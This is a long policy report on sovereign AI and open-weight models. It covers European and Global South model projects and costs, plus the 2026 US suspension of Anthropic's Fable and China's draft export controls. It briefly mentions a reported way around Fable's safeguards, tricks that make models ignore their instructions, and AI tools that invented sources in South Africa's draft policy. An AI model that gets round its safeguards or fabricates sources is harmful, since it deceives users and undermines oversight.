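| Money | 20 million Swiss francs for the wider programme, plus computing time | 14.5 million złoty (about €3.4 million) for the first phase | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 alone | €37.4 million over three years |
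| Computing | Up to 4,096 Nvidia chips | Far less, since others trained the base models | 3,000 Nvidia chips for Mistral Large 3 | Time on European public supercomputers |
| What is open | Weights, code and data recipes | Weights, some for non-commercial use only | Weights of some models | Weights, code and data, by its own plan |
| Remaining dependence | American chips | Foreign base models and American chips | American chips and partly foreign investors | American chips |

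**Apertus** came out in September 2025. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. They left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

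Training Apertus would have taken about 5.3 million chip-hours if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $10 million. Staff, failed trials and data would cost extra. Its developers reported results close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, but Apertus was well behind the closed frontier models of its time. Swisscom, the national telecoms company, offers it to business customers.

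Switzerland mainly got knowledge for its money. Its researchers know what went into the model and how to train another one, and outsiders can check their work.

**PLLuM** is a family of Polish models that a group led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology released in February 2025. The developers continued training Meta's Llama and some of Mistral's models on Polish text. Because copyright limited how open the results could be, the versions licensed for commercial use were trained on about 30 billion tokens of Polish, while the non-commercial ones used about 150 billion. Training a model as large as Apertus on 30 billion tokens takes a five-hundredth of the computing that 15 trillion would. The ministry that paid for PLLuM chose it for an assistant in mObywatel, the Polish government's app for citizens.

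This route is cheap, but Poland's next generation of models depends on what Meta, Mistral or somebody else decides to publish.

Mistral, based in Paris, releases some models openly and keeps others closed. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. The European Commission praises the company's "high-performance" models as a sovereign alternative. However, *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), says they are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems and cost more per token. This suggests that a buyer who wants the best open model will often choose a Chinese one. But Mistral has customers that a university project could not easily serve, such as the shipping company CMA CGM and the French armed forces.

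**OpenEuroLLM** started in February 2025, with Charles University in Prague as coordinator. Its 20 partners, which include universities, companies and supercomputing centres, want to build models that cover all 24 official EU languages and several others. Pooling resources makes sense for a language like Maltese, which commercial developers have little reason to serve. But the budget is €37.4 million, which is less than €2 million per partner and less than a tenth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. The project also depends partly on an American company, AMD, which in 2024 bought the project's other leader, the Finnish laboratory Silo AI. The project runs until early 2028, so it can't yet be judged by its final models.

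Portugal has combined two of these routes. It committed €5.5 million to Amália, a model for European Portuguese built on EuroLLM. A European consortium trained EuroLLM from scratch, so Amália's base model is European, unlike Llama. Britain's Lumen Sovereign is still a plan, with no users or test results to compare.

### Public models, purchases or computing?

In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026) argues for funding open models as public infrastructure. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, wrote the paper for an institute at the École normale supérieure in Paris. She accepts that adopting an existing open model saves money and skilled staff. But a government that only downloads a Chinese model doesn't learn how its developers made it, and can do little to maintain it if they stop. She therefore wants every such adoption to come with an exit plan.

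Her proposals for public money are quite specific:

- Every model project that gets it should at least meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires detailed information about the training data but not the data itself.
- Projects that publish more should get more money and computing time, and open projects should have a fixed share of public computing reserved for them.
- Funding should cover finished products and their upkeep as well as research.
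- Legal safeguards should keep publicly funded models public if a company is sold.

Baker illustrates the last point with MySQL, a Scandinavian open-source database now owned by the American company Oracle. Its founders copied the code and continued it as MariaDB, under a foundation. If a foreign company bought Mistral, customers could keep its published weights, but outsiders couldn't continue developing the models nearly as easily without the training data and code.

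Apertus seems to meet Baker's minimum standard. Mistral's models don't, because the company keeps the details of its training data private, and the Llama-based versions of PLLuM probably don't either, because Meta does the same. So Europe's most successful model developer couldn't get a grant for its models unless it revealed much more. That may be a fair condition for public money, but Mistral might well refuse it. Baker also leaves open how a public project could pay for training frontier models, which is the hardest part of her case.

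CFG proposes that governments prepare for the misuse of powerful models that Europe doesn't control, with safety standards for releases, incident monitoring and better defences for critical infrastructure. It also proposes that public bodies direct some of their spending to European open-weight developers, including firms smaller than Mistral. CFG prefers this to subsidies. It puts total public procurement in the EU at about €2 trillion a year, but that includes roads and medicines, and only a tiny part is available for AI.

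CFG's distinction between buying and subsidizing is also weak, because a purchase can include a subsidy. Suppose a ministry could get a job done with a Chinese model on a European cloud for €1 million, but pays Mistral €1.3 million. (These figures are invented.) The extra €300,000 is in effect a subsidy. It has an advantage over a grant, since Mistral gets it only by delivering something the ministry can use. But it comes out of a budget for health or tax collection, where voters are unlikely to notice it. CFG sees part of this danger and opposes buying open models where closed ones are clearly better, because poor services could discredit the idea of sovereignty.

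The first track seems useful whoever wins the second, because criminals in Europe can download the same weights whether or not a ministry there buys from Mistral.

Most of the money is going to computing. The EU opened a call for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, on 30 July 2026 and hopes to mobilize €20 billion for them, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). That is more than 500 times the cost of OpenEuroLLM. Each centre would have the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at a third of their top speed, one gigafactory could repeat the main training run of Apertus in about three days.

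Computing would then no longer be the main obstacle for models of that size. Europe would still need enough customers to keep the machines in use and people who can train the models. CFG counts fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy for advanced AI engineers. Both CFG and Baker suggest giving open projects better access to public computing, which would at least connect the two kinds of spending.

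Others doubt that Europe should try to build frontier models at all. *Cloud* quotes Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as saying in September that Europe doesn't have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, wants Europe to put less effort into its own frontier models and more into using AI in industry, which would benefit Siemens, the company he chairs. Yet the annexes to the proposed act, from June, list frontier AI among the "grand challenges" that Europe should take on.

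The economic argument for adoption is good, since a factory gains from using a model no matter who made it. But the argument assumes that foreign developers will keep supplying strong models. Relying on their closed models would continue the dependence the Commission set out to reduce. Europe could keep using open models it had already downloaded if the supply stopped, but the best of these are mostly Chinese. A strategy of adoption therefore relies on Chinese open weights more than von der Leyen's speech suggests.

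### Who uses the European models?

Download figures are discouraging. In the Hugging Face data that Longpre and colleagues analysed, French and German organizations had much smaller shares of downloads for recent models than for the whole period since 2020. Baker cites later figures in which Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads over a year, and notes that the six most-used models on OpenRouter on 14 July 2026 were all Chinese. These counts miss some European use, such as use of repackaged or privately run Mistral models.

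Revenue is better evidence because customers had to pay. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that the company's revenue was running at more than $400 million a year. That is substantial, though Anthropic's reported annual pace that August was about 160 times as high. Mistral's revenue also includes sales of closed models and services, so it doesn't measure demand for open weights.

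Governments have so far done more to buy European hosting than European models. In April 2026 the Commission hired four mostly European groups to supply it with cloud services, according to *Cloud*. The Commission also runs its own messaging system on open-source software. Swisscom's customers have been offered Apertus, and PLLuM has been chosen for a government app, but this doesn't show that people find the models useful.

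Baker proposes counting voluntary and compulsory use separately and asking people who have no choice whether they are satisfied. By that standard, a million Poles asking the mObywatel assistant a question would be weak evidence for PLLuM if the app offered no other model. The number who came back with a second question, or gave up and phoned the office, would be more informative.

Baker's experience at Mozilla suggests that quality may not be enough. Its Firefox browser won many users after 2004, then lost most of its share once Google promoted Chrome on its own websites and made it the default on Android phones. European competition law now restricts some of these practices, but Baker thinks only building products will show how much that helps. Unlike Firefox, PLLuM has the advantage of a government app already on millions of phones.

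## Open models in the strategies of Global South countries

Poland built its national models cheaply by further training foreign open models. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, led a Latin American project that did the same for about $550,000. India has instead paid companies to train models from scratch. Kenya, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa have expressed concern about dependence on foreign technology in the strategies they have drafted.

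### What these governments want

Self-reliance is the most common theme in these strategies. The Indian government briefing *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) says that home-grown AI "safeguards strategic autonomy". According to Kenya's strategy, reliance on foreign money may limit the "sustainability and autonomy" of local projects. Nigeria's strategy aims at "reducing the cost and dependence on virtual AI environments", according to ICTworks, a website about technology in development work.

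Governments also want models that know their languages and countries. CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, says in La Nación's *Inteligencia artificial* that leading models make things up 20 to 40 per cent more often about Latin America than about the Global North. At that rate, a model that made up 10 answers in 100 about the Global North would make up 12 to 14 in 100 about Latin America.

A third reason is control of data. NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* quotes S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, as saying that government offices use open-weight models because "the data does not leak out of the country". A downloaded foreign model serves this purpose as well as an Indian one.

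The most emotional argument is about colonialism. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI, warned in November 2026 that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). His company sells a domestic alternative with government support, though he isn't a government official.

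Another argument for open models is that they give countries bargaining power. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop in June 2026, finds that few countries hope to make everything themselves. Most want assured access to foreign models and enough capacity at home to manage if a supplier cuts them off. That capacity gives suppliers less reason to threaten a cut-off. Some countries also have something to trade, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, but many don't. Even an effective threat to withhold such resources may work only once, because the supplier will then look for other partners.

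The memo also finds that biological attacks, rogue AI and other large-scale dangers have not been central to these debates. So the main argument against open weights, that they increase these dangers, has had little influence on the governments that most want them. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable, foreign reactions were mostly about the American "kill switch", although the episode also drew attention to the model's capabilities.

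### Three projects compared

The table compares an Indian model, a Latin American one and the larger of Singapore's newest SEA-LION models. Singapore is far richer than the other countries covered here, but it also builds models for its poorer neighbours. The operation counts are estimates from the usual rule of thumb.

| | Sarvam 105B | Latam-GPT | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Computing worth ₹247 crore ($28 million), partly subsidized | $550,000 | S$70 million for the wider national programme |
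| Training | 7.2 × 10²³ operations | 1.3 × 10²³ operations | 32 Nvidia chips for about nine days |
| Base model | None | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |
| Release | Weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence | Weights, under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | Weights |
| Evidence of use | The company's own assistant | 891 downloads shown in July 2026 | Indonesian companies built on an earlier version |

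### India: subsidized computing and models from scratch

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The cabinet planned to spend ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, over five years. (A crore is ten million.) Computing gets the largest share, ₹4,563 crore, and models get ₹1,971 crore.

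India has been slow to spend the money. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports actual spending of ₹19 crore in the first year, a revised estimate of ₹800 crore for the second and a budget of ₹1,000 crore for the third, which together make up about 18 per cent of the five-year total.

Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays part of the rent for approved users. The scheme had more than 45,000 chips by June 2026. It is hard to establish how much people use them, because the published figures conflict. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives 9.3 million approved chip-hours across all projects. But Mint's *BharatGen is India's highest-funded AI entity after receiving $112 mn from govt* reports that one recipient, the non-profit consortium BharatGen, got 13,642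 chips for a year, or about 120 million chip-hours. The official figure would make more sense if it were in chip-days.

Most of India's promised computing subsidy goes to a few model builders. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis of 304 approvals up to October 2026 by the news site ThePrint. Sixteen approvals for model builders accounted for 83 per cent of the subsidy. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8 per cent, and some researchers got only ₹18.

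Sarvam 105B is the best-documented result. Sarvam trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and published the weights in February 2026, along with a smaller model. The 105B model uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so training took about a ninth of the computing that Switzerland's Apertus needed. The government describes the ₹247 crore as support, but Mint calls it the total bill. If Mint is right, the scheme's 40 per cent discount would put the public share at about ₹99 crore, or $11 million.

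Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* claims that the model beats rivals in 90 per cent of comparisons in Indian languages. Sarvam designed that test and used Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. The model did poorly in an outside test of general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gives it 18 points on the Intelligence Index, against 33 for gpt-oss-120b, which was already free to download. Both results could be right, since a model can be good at Tamil conversation and bad at hard programming problems.

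There is some evidence that Sarvam's models are being used. One runs the company's assistant, Indus, and a smaller one runs a service for automated conversations. The government credits that service with more than 100 million interactions, but the count may include callers who hung up without getting help. The agency behind Aadhaar, India's identity system, is also due to get a custom version of Sarvam's technology in ten languages, running on the agency's own machines.

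**Chariot-1**, which Krishnan launched on 25 November 2026, is much smaller. Its largest version has 10.7 billion parameters and uses 4 billion for each token. The same training run also produced two smaller versions for weaker machines.

Chariot-1's developers map 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, so that the model can connect similar words in Hindi and Bengali even though the two languages use different scripts. CIOL's *IndiaAI Mission-Backed Chariot Launches Indigenous Foundation Models for Indian Languages* names "OpenAI's GPT tokenizer" as the baseline for the company's claim of up to 2.5 times fewer tokens. That baseline probably wasn't GPT-4o's tokenizer, at least for Bengali. If it were, Roy and colleagues' figures would imply that Chariot-1 needs fewer tokens for Bengali than GPT-4o needs for English.

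The shared alphabet is open source, but CIOL reports no licence for the model's weights and names no users. All the published test results come from the company.

### An Indian company sells Chinese models

In November 2026, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that sells access to open models running on machines in India. The models include DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi from China, as well as Google's Gemma, according to *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026). Critics asked why a company with government support for an Indian model was selling access to Chinese ones.

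Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied that Token Factory runs on chips the company obtained without subsidy (CIOL, *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU*). Krishnan also defended the company, saying that AI firms need revenue and that Sarvam is still working towards a trillion-parameter model.

The episode is a problem for the "digital colony" argument but is consistent with the argument about data. A bank in Mumbai that uses Kimi through Token Factory can keep its records in India without sending them to Moonshot or an American cloud company. The episode also suggests that Sarvam's customers want something its own model doesn't give them. Training models from scratch may still have helped, because the engineers who learned to do it can also run other people's models.

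### Latin America: a regional model on an American base

CENIA worked with about 60 institutions in 15 countries on Latam-GPT, presented it in February 2026, and released the weights on 1 June. The developers continued training Llama 3.1 70B on about 300 billion tokens, mostly in Spanish and Portuguese. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed and cost $2 an hour each, the main run would have cost about $200,000. That is within the $550,000 budget given in an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, although the budget may not cover much of the partners' work.

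Latam GPT's developers trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. In NPLA's *Lohnt sich der Traum von einer lateinamerikanischen KI?* (2026), Eugenio Herrera-Berg, an engineer at CENIA, concedes that relying on Amazon is a contradiction but says that the project lacked computing power of its own and that some alliances make sense for a time. The project has since formed another alliance with Microsoft, which is giving it $250,000 in cloud credits and now runs the model on its cloud, according to CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT*. The credits expire in February 2027.

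Meta also has some control over the project through its licence. Anyone who builds a model on Llama 3.1 and distributes it has to put "Llama" at the start of its name, so the official file is called Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* warns of a less visible dependence, since an adapted model can inherit the base model's cultural biases and its way of splitting words into tokens.

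The released model is a mixed success. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, vgaraujov tested it on more than 100,000 questions about Latin American food, places, traditions and people. It got 39.5 per cent right, against 37.6 per cent for Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 70B and 31.3 per cent for Google's newer and smaller Gemma 4 31B. But Gemma did better on a smaller set of human-reviewed regional questions (67 against 54 per cent) and on general knowledge and reasoning in Spanish (83 against 46 per cent). For most work, a Peruvian ministry would probably do better with Gemma.

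Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page shows 891 downloads, very few for a model meant for a region of more than 600 million people. Companies could also use the model through a hosting provider, and the count would exclude most of that use.

vgaraujov asks whether the data might be worth more than the model. New open models will soon replace this one, while developers anywhere can use the collected text and test questions to improve or check theirs. Durán seems to agree, since he hopes that Latam-GPT won't last long and that leading models will get better at Latin America. Brazil and Chile have nonetheless agreed to train a second version together. This makes sense for computing, because Brazil has 88 per cent of the 17,330 AI chips counted in the region's clusters and Chile has 2 per cent, according to La Tercera's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*.

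### African strategies

Kenya's and Nigeria's strategies show how hard it is for countries to plan for independence without involving the companies they depend on. Kenya's strategy names Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia as investors. Nigeria's strategy lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the stakeholders who helped formulate it. Egypt's draft strategy aims for more than 250 local AI companies and includes university programmes that foreign firms help design.

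Nigeria has gone furthest towards a national model. In September 2025 its government launched N-ATLAS, which the Nigerian company Awarri built on Meta's Llama 3 8B for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The model is small enough that a clinic could run it on a graphics card. In Kenya, the charity Jacaranda Health built a local-language model before the state did, adapting a Llama model to Swahili for a text-message service that answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Its model therefore has a clear purpose and real users, which most national models lack.

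South Africa's draft policy described foreign infrastructure as a risk to privacy and security. The government had to withdraw the draft because AI tools used in the writing had invented some of its sources and nobody had checked them. ICTworks takes this as proof that the country can't escape foreign tools, but a South African model might have invented sources too.

### What China, the United States and Nvidia offer

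China offers models and help with using them. In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi Jinping presented China as a provider of international public goods in AI and promised to train people in developing countries. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes how China promotes its open models directly to governments through the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai, and through partnerships with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A ministry that trains its staff on Qwen may well choose Qwen again, and it could also start buying from Chinese cloud and chip companies.

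There is little data on how well these strategies have worked. Download counts by publisher don't show where the users are. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It attributed this partly to DeepSeek's chatbot being free. Use of the chatbot is evidence of Chinese influence but not of digital sovereignty, because the chatbot runs on DeepSeek's servers.

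The American AI Exports Program, which Donald Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications from groups of American companies. The US government wants other countries to build on American technology before they build on China's. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarizes Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri's argument that many buyers would rather define sovereignty for themselves. Scanlon and Chilukuri want the packages to include carefully evaluated open-weight models and credible local partners. This would compete more directly with China's offer, since a package of closed models leaves the power to shut them off in America.

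Stanford FSI suggests the United States could also promise access to frontier models in return for safety commitments. But many governments don't see the United States as a reliable partner, and few put catastrophic risks first.

A country can have ties to the United States and still use Chinese models. India has joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, while an Indian company hosts the Chinese model Kimi. The United Arab Emirates has ordered large numbers of American chips, and in September 2025 its researchers released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights make this easy because a government can use a Chinese model without signing any agreement with China.

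Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips. In Dubai in February 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told officials from 150 countries that "every country needs sovereign AI" and that putting a national language and culture into a model was "not that costly". ICTworks calls this a sales channel. But Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's head for Latin America, told La Nación that the region should concentrate on using existing tools rather than try to do everything from scratch. Nvidia can benefit from either approach, since adapting and running existing models also takes chips.

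### Are national models worth the money?

ICTworks makes the harshest case against sovereign models. It puts planned spending by the four largest American cloud companies at $690 billion in 2026, more than 500 times the budget of India's five-year AI mission. It argues that a poor country can't match that spending, that its "sovereign" model will still run on foreign chips, often in foreign data centres, and that the money could have gone to clinics or schools.

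The comparison is unfair to projects like Latam-GPT, which cost little and never tried to compete at the frontier, but it is fairer to India, whose government is backing trillion-parameter models. Mint reports that chips make up as much as 90 per cent of infrastructure costs for companies that build models, so much of India's subsidy ends up with foreign chip makers. The scheme offers chips from AMD and Google as well as Nvidia, and one subsidized company trained its models on Google's chips.

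Demand for chips in India also seems to fall short of supply. Financial Express quotes a report that nearly 80 per cent of the mission's chips sit unused. It also cites the research firm Rhodium Group, which found that most Indian companies send their AI work to global clouds and that few start-ups train models. Suppliers may now sell spare capacity abroad, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The suppliers bear much of the cost of idle chips if the subsidy is paid only for approved use, as it appears to be.

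Another critic, Sahdev (2026), accepts the goal but would spend the money on data rather than computing. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, whereas nobody else will collect data in India's smaller languages. The Latin American evidence supports this argument, since CENIA's text and test questions look likely to stay useful for longer than its model. The argument is weaker for a company that needs chips now to learn how to train models, because it can't make up the lost years of practice later.

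The reply to these critics is that a country with no capacity of its own can't bargain or judge what it buys. Somebody in Nigeria has to be able to test a supplier's claim that its model works well in Yoruba, and the ministry needs engineers who can move the work to another model if the supplier doubles its price. By the earlier price formula, a cheaper alternative limits what a supplier can charge only if the buyer can switch to it.

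This is a good argument for local skill, though it doesn't always justify a national model. CENIA's questions helped one independent researcher find out within weeks where Latam-GPT was better and worse than Gemma. A health ministry could test every available model with a few hundred questions and some nurses to mark the answers. South Africa's invented sources show what can happen when a government lacks even basic checks. Singapore is the best case for going beyond testing, because its team has already changed suppliers several times and can reject the next base model. India's example also supports going further, but at greater expense. The country has gained companies that can train and host models, but its first large model trails free alternatives in general ability.

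India may be shifting its subsidies towards running models. Business Standard (2026) quotes an industry estimate that more than 60 per cent of start-ups asking for chips want to run models, while only a small group trains large ones. Krishnan says that the subsidy has so far covered training and that the ministry is working out how to support inference. An inference subsidy would help a clinic in Bihar whether it chose Sarvam's model or Kimi.

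## Whether foreign open models give real sovereignty: the tests of 2026

The US government can cut off the clinic in Bihar if it uses Claude, and the Chinese government can stop the next version of Kimi from reaching it if it runs that model instead. In June 2026, an American order took two closed models offline for everyone, and in October, Beijing proposed export controls on the weights of the largest Chinese models. These are the nearest things to natural experiments on digital sovereignty, meaning events that change people's circumstances without a researcher arranging them. The American episode is easier to judge because it ended, while the Chinese controls were still a draft in late November.

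### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order relied on export control powers, which can apply to foreigners inside the United States because American law can treat giving them access to a technology as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

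Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It says the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The letter gave no details, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

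The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days before it lifted the controls altogether, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted them on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. Fable came back on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Opus 4.8 would now handle some routine tasks, including coding and debugging (RANE, 2026), so a customer who had tested Fable for debugging would have had to test again.

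Dan Shipper's team, which had used Fable for nearly all its coding, moved to OpenAI's Codex within hours, according to the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. But Codex is also American, so a foreign ministry that made the same switch would still have depended on the US government.

Open weights would have been of limited use during those 19 days, because anyone who lost Fable could still use Opus 4.8, which was probably better than GLM-5.2, one of the best open models that month. Apart from having to switch, customers of closed models were therefore no worse off than people already using open models. Open weights would have helped much more if the order had covered every American model, or had lasted long enough for open models to overtake the closed ones still on sale.

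Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that calls a frontier model, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically, and to check which foreign employees use those tools. Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. Such a scale might stop a minor flaw from causing another shutdown.

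Thoughtworks links the episode to plans for national models in Britain and Korea. BAE Systems, HSBC and other large institutions joined a coalition to design Lumen Sovereign, with £500 million of government funding. It is hard to say how much of this the June order caused, since governments rarely arrange that much money in a few weeks.

### What Beijing proposed

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their export control list, 23 of them in AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. Some exports would be illegal, such as models trained on China's most sensitive data. For frontier models, developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that meets at least one of three tests:

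- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk (2026) counts four such Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached this level, and the largest took about a fifth as much.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in performance, usage, safety or some other measure. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count, so a fairly weak model could qualify by being popular.

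Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's explanation that terrorists or other malicious groups could misuse the technology. Amodei has the same worry about proliferation. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, which seems more likely, since a model's size or popularity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

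The rules would depend on how foreign users access a model. The table combines Akin's account with The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| How a foreign ministry gets a covered model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a Chinese company's app or API | No control |
| From weights that are already public | Exempt |
| From weights that a developer publishes later | Licence, possibly automatic |
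| From the developer's own data centre abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| As a private copy that the developer installs on the ministry's servers | Ordinary licence |

The online service would be the easiest for a ministry to get, but it leaves the ministry most dependent on its supplier. An unpublished model on the ministry's own machines would be the hardest to get.

The draft's effect on open releases depends on what "automatic" means. The commerce ministry says such exports could go ahead as soon as the developer registers them. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that China has no procedure for automatic technology licences, though automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. A two-week wait would hardly matter, but Colville warns that Beijing could later use the same procedure to delay or block releases.

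The scope is also unclear. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models answer more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might need a licence because it supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on OpenRouter.

The announcement immediately required developers to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including transfers already under way, until the final list is in force. Within a week, an account linked to Chinese state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the report named no model versions or destinations. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according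 to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and five days later Akin still described the new list as a proposal. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can. The quick registrations support the first point.

### Why the next Chinese models are late

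Two important Chinese models are late or likely to be, but the reported causes are American. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. Reuters' anonymous sources, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, blame better defences against distillation and a new American rule on computing. Their account isn't conclusive, because people inside these companies may find it safer to blame Washington than Beijing. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, so the Chinese controls could cover it too.

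The American rule took effect on 19 November. It requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before they rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which would need about 15 months to repeat the training of DeepSeek V4 Pro if they ran at a third of their top speed. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

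Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents most of its computing abroad. If it lost all of that rented computing, it would expect to release a major model every 12 months or more instead of every six. If each new Kimi model is three months behind the frontier at release, a user who depends on Moonshot would be nine months behind just before the next release on a six-month cycle, and 15 months behind on a 12-month cycle.

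Other developers may fare better. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Z.AI and DeepSeek have been adapting their work to Huawei's chips, though nobody yet knows whether the chips can sustain long training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives a speculative forecast that Chinese models could fall nine months behind.

A ministry that chose a Chinese model to escape American control is still partly exposed to it. The United States can't control the copy already on the ministry's servers, but it can delay the next version by restricting access to chips in a third country.

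### What a ministry would keep

Suppose a tax ministry has adapted Kimi K3 to its national language and runs it on two servers, each with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Then Moonshot stops publishing models, and the country can no longer buy foreign AI chips. This would be worse than either event of 2026.

After a month, the ministry would hardly have noticed a difference, because K3 would still sort letters as well as before and the people who installed it would still be there. A ministry that relied on Fable would have had to find another model the same evening.

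After a year, the model wouldn't know the new tax rules. Staff could include the rules in each request, but that would make every answer slower. Fine-tuning would be better, although it takes many more chips than running the model. People would also have found new ways to trick K3 into ignoring its instructions, and Moonshot wouldn't be publishing a fix. If the ministry started six months behind the frontier, and closed models kept gaining 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap would have grown from 7.5 points to 22.5. The wider gap wouldn't matter much for sorting letters, but it would for detecting fraud, because fraudsters could use newer models.

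At the same pace, the gap would reach 52.5 points after three years, but broken hardware might be the more urgent problem. K3 barely fits on eight B300s, so one failed chip stops a whole server. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year (an invented rate), the ministry would lose two or three of its 16 over that time. It could use the remaining parts to keep one server running, with half the original capacity. Some of the engineers who adapted the model would probably have left, and their successors would have nobody at Moonshot to ask.

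The ministry is much better off if Moonshot alone stops publishing open models. It could then move to another open model, using the training text and test questions it had collected for K3, as long as somebody else still publishes good ones.

### Who supplies the base models

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of the index, reports that 50 of the 139 projects listed were building language models as of January 2026. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 built on an existing open model, and four did both.

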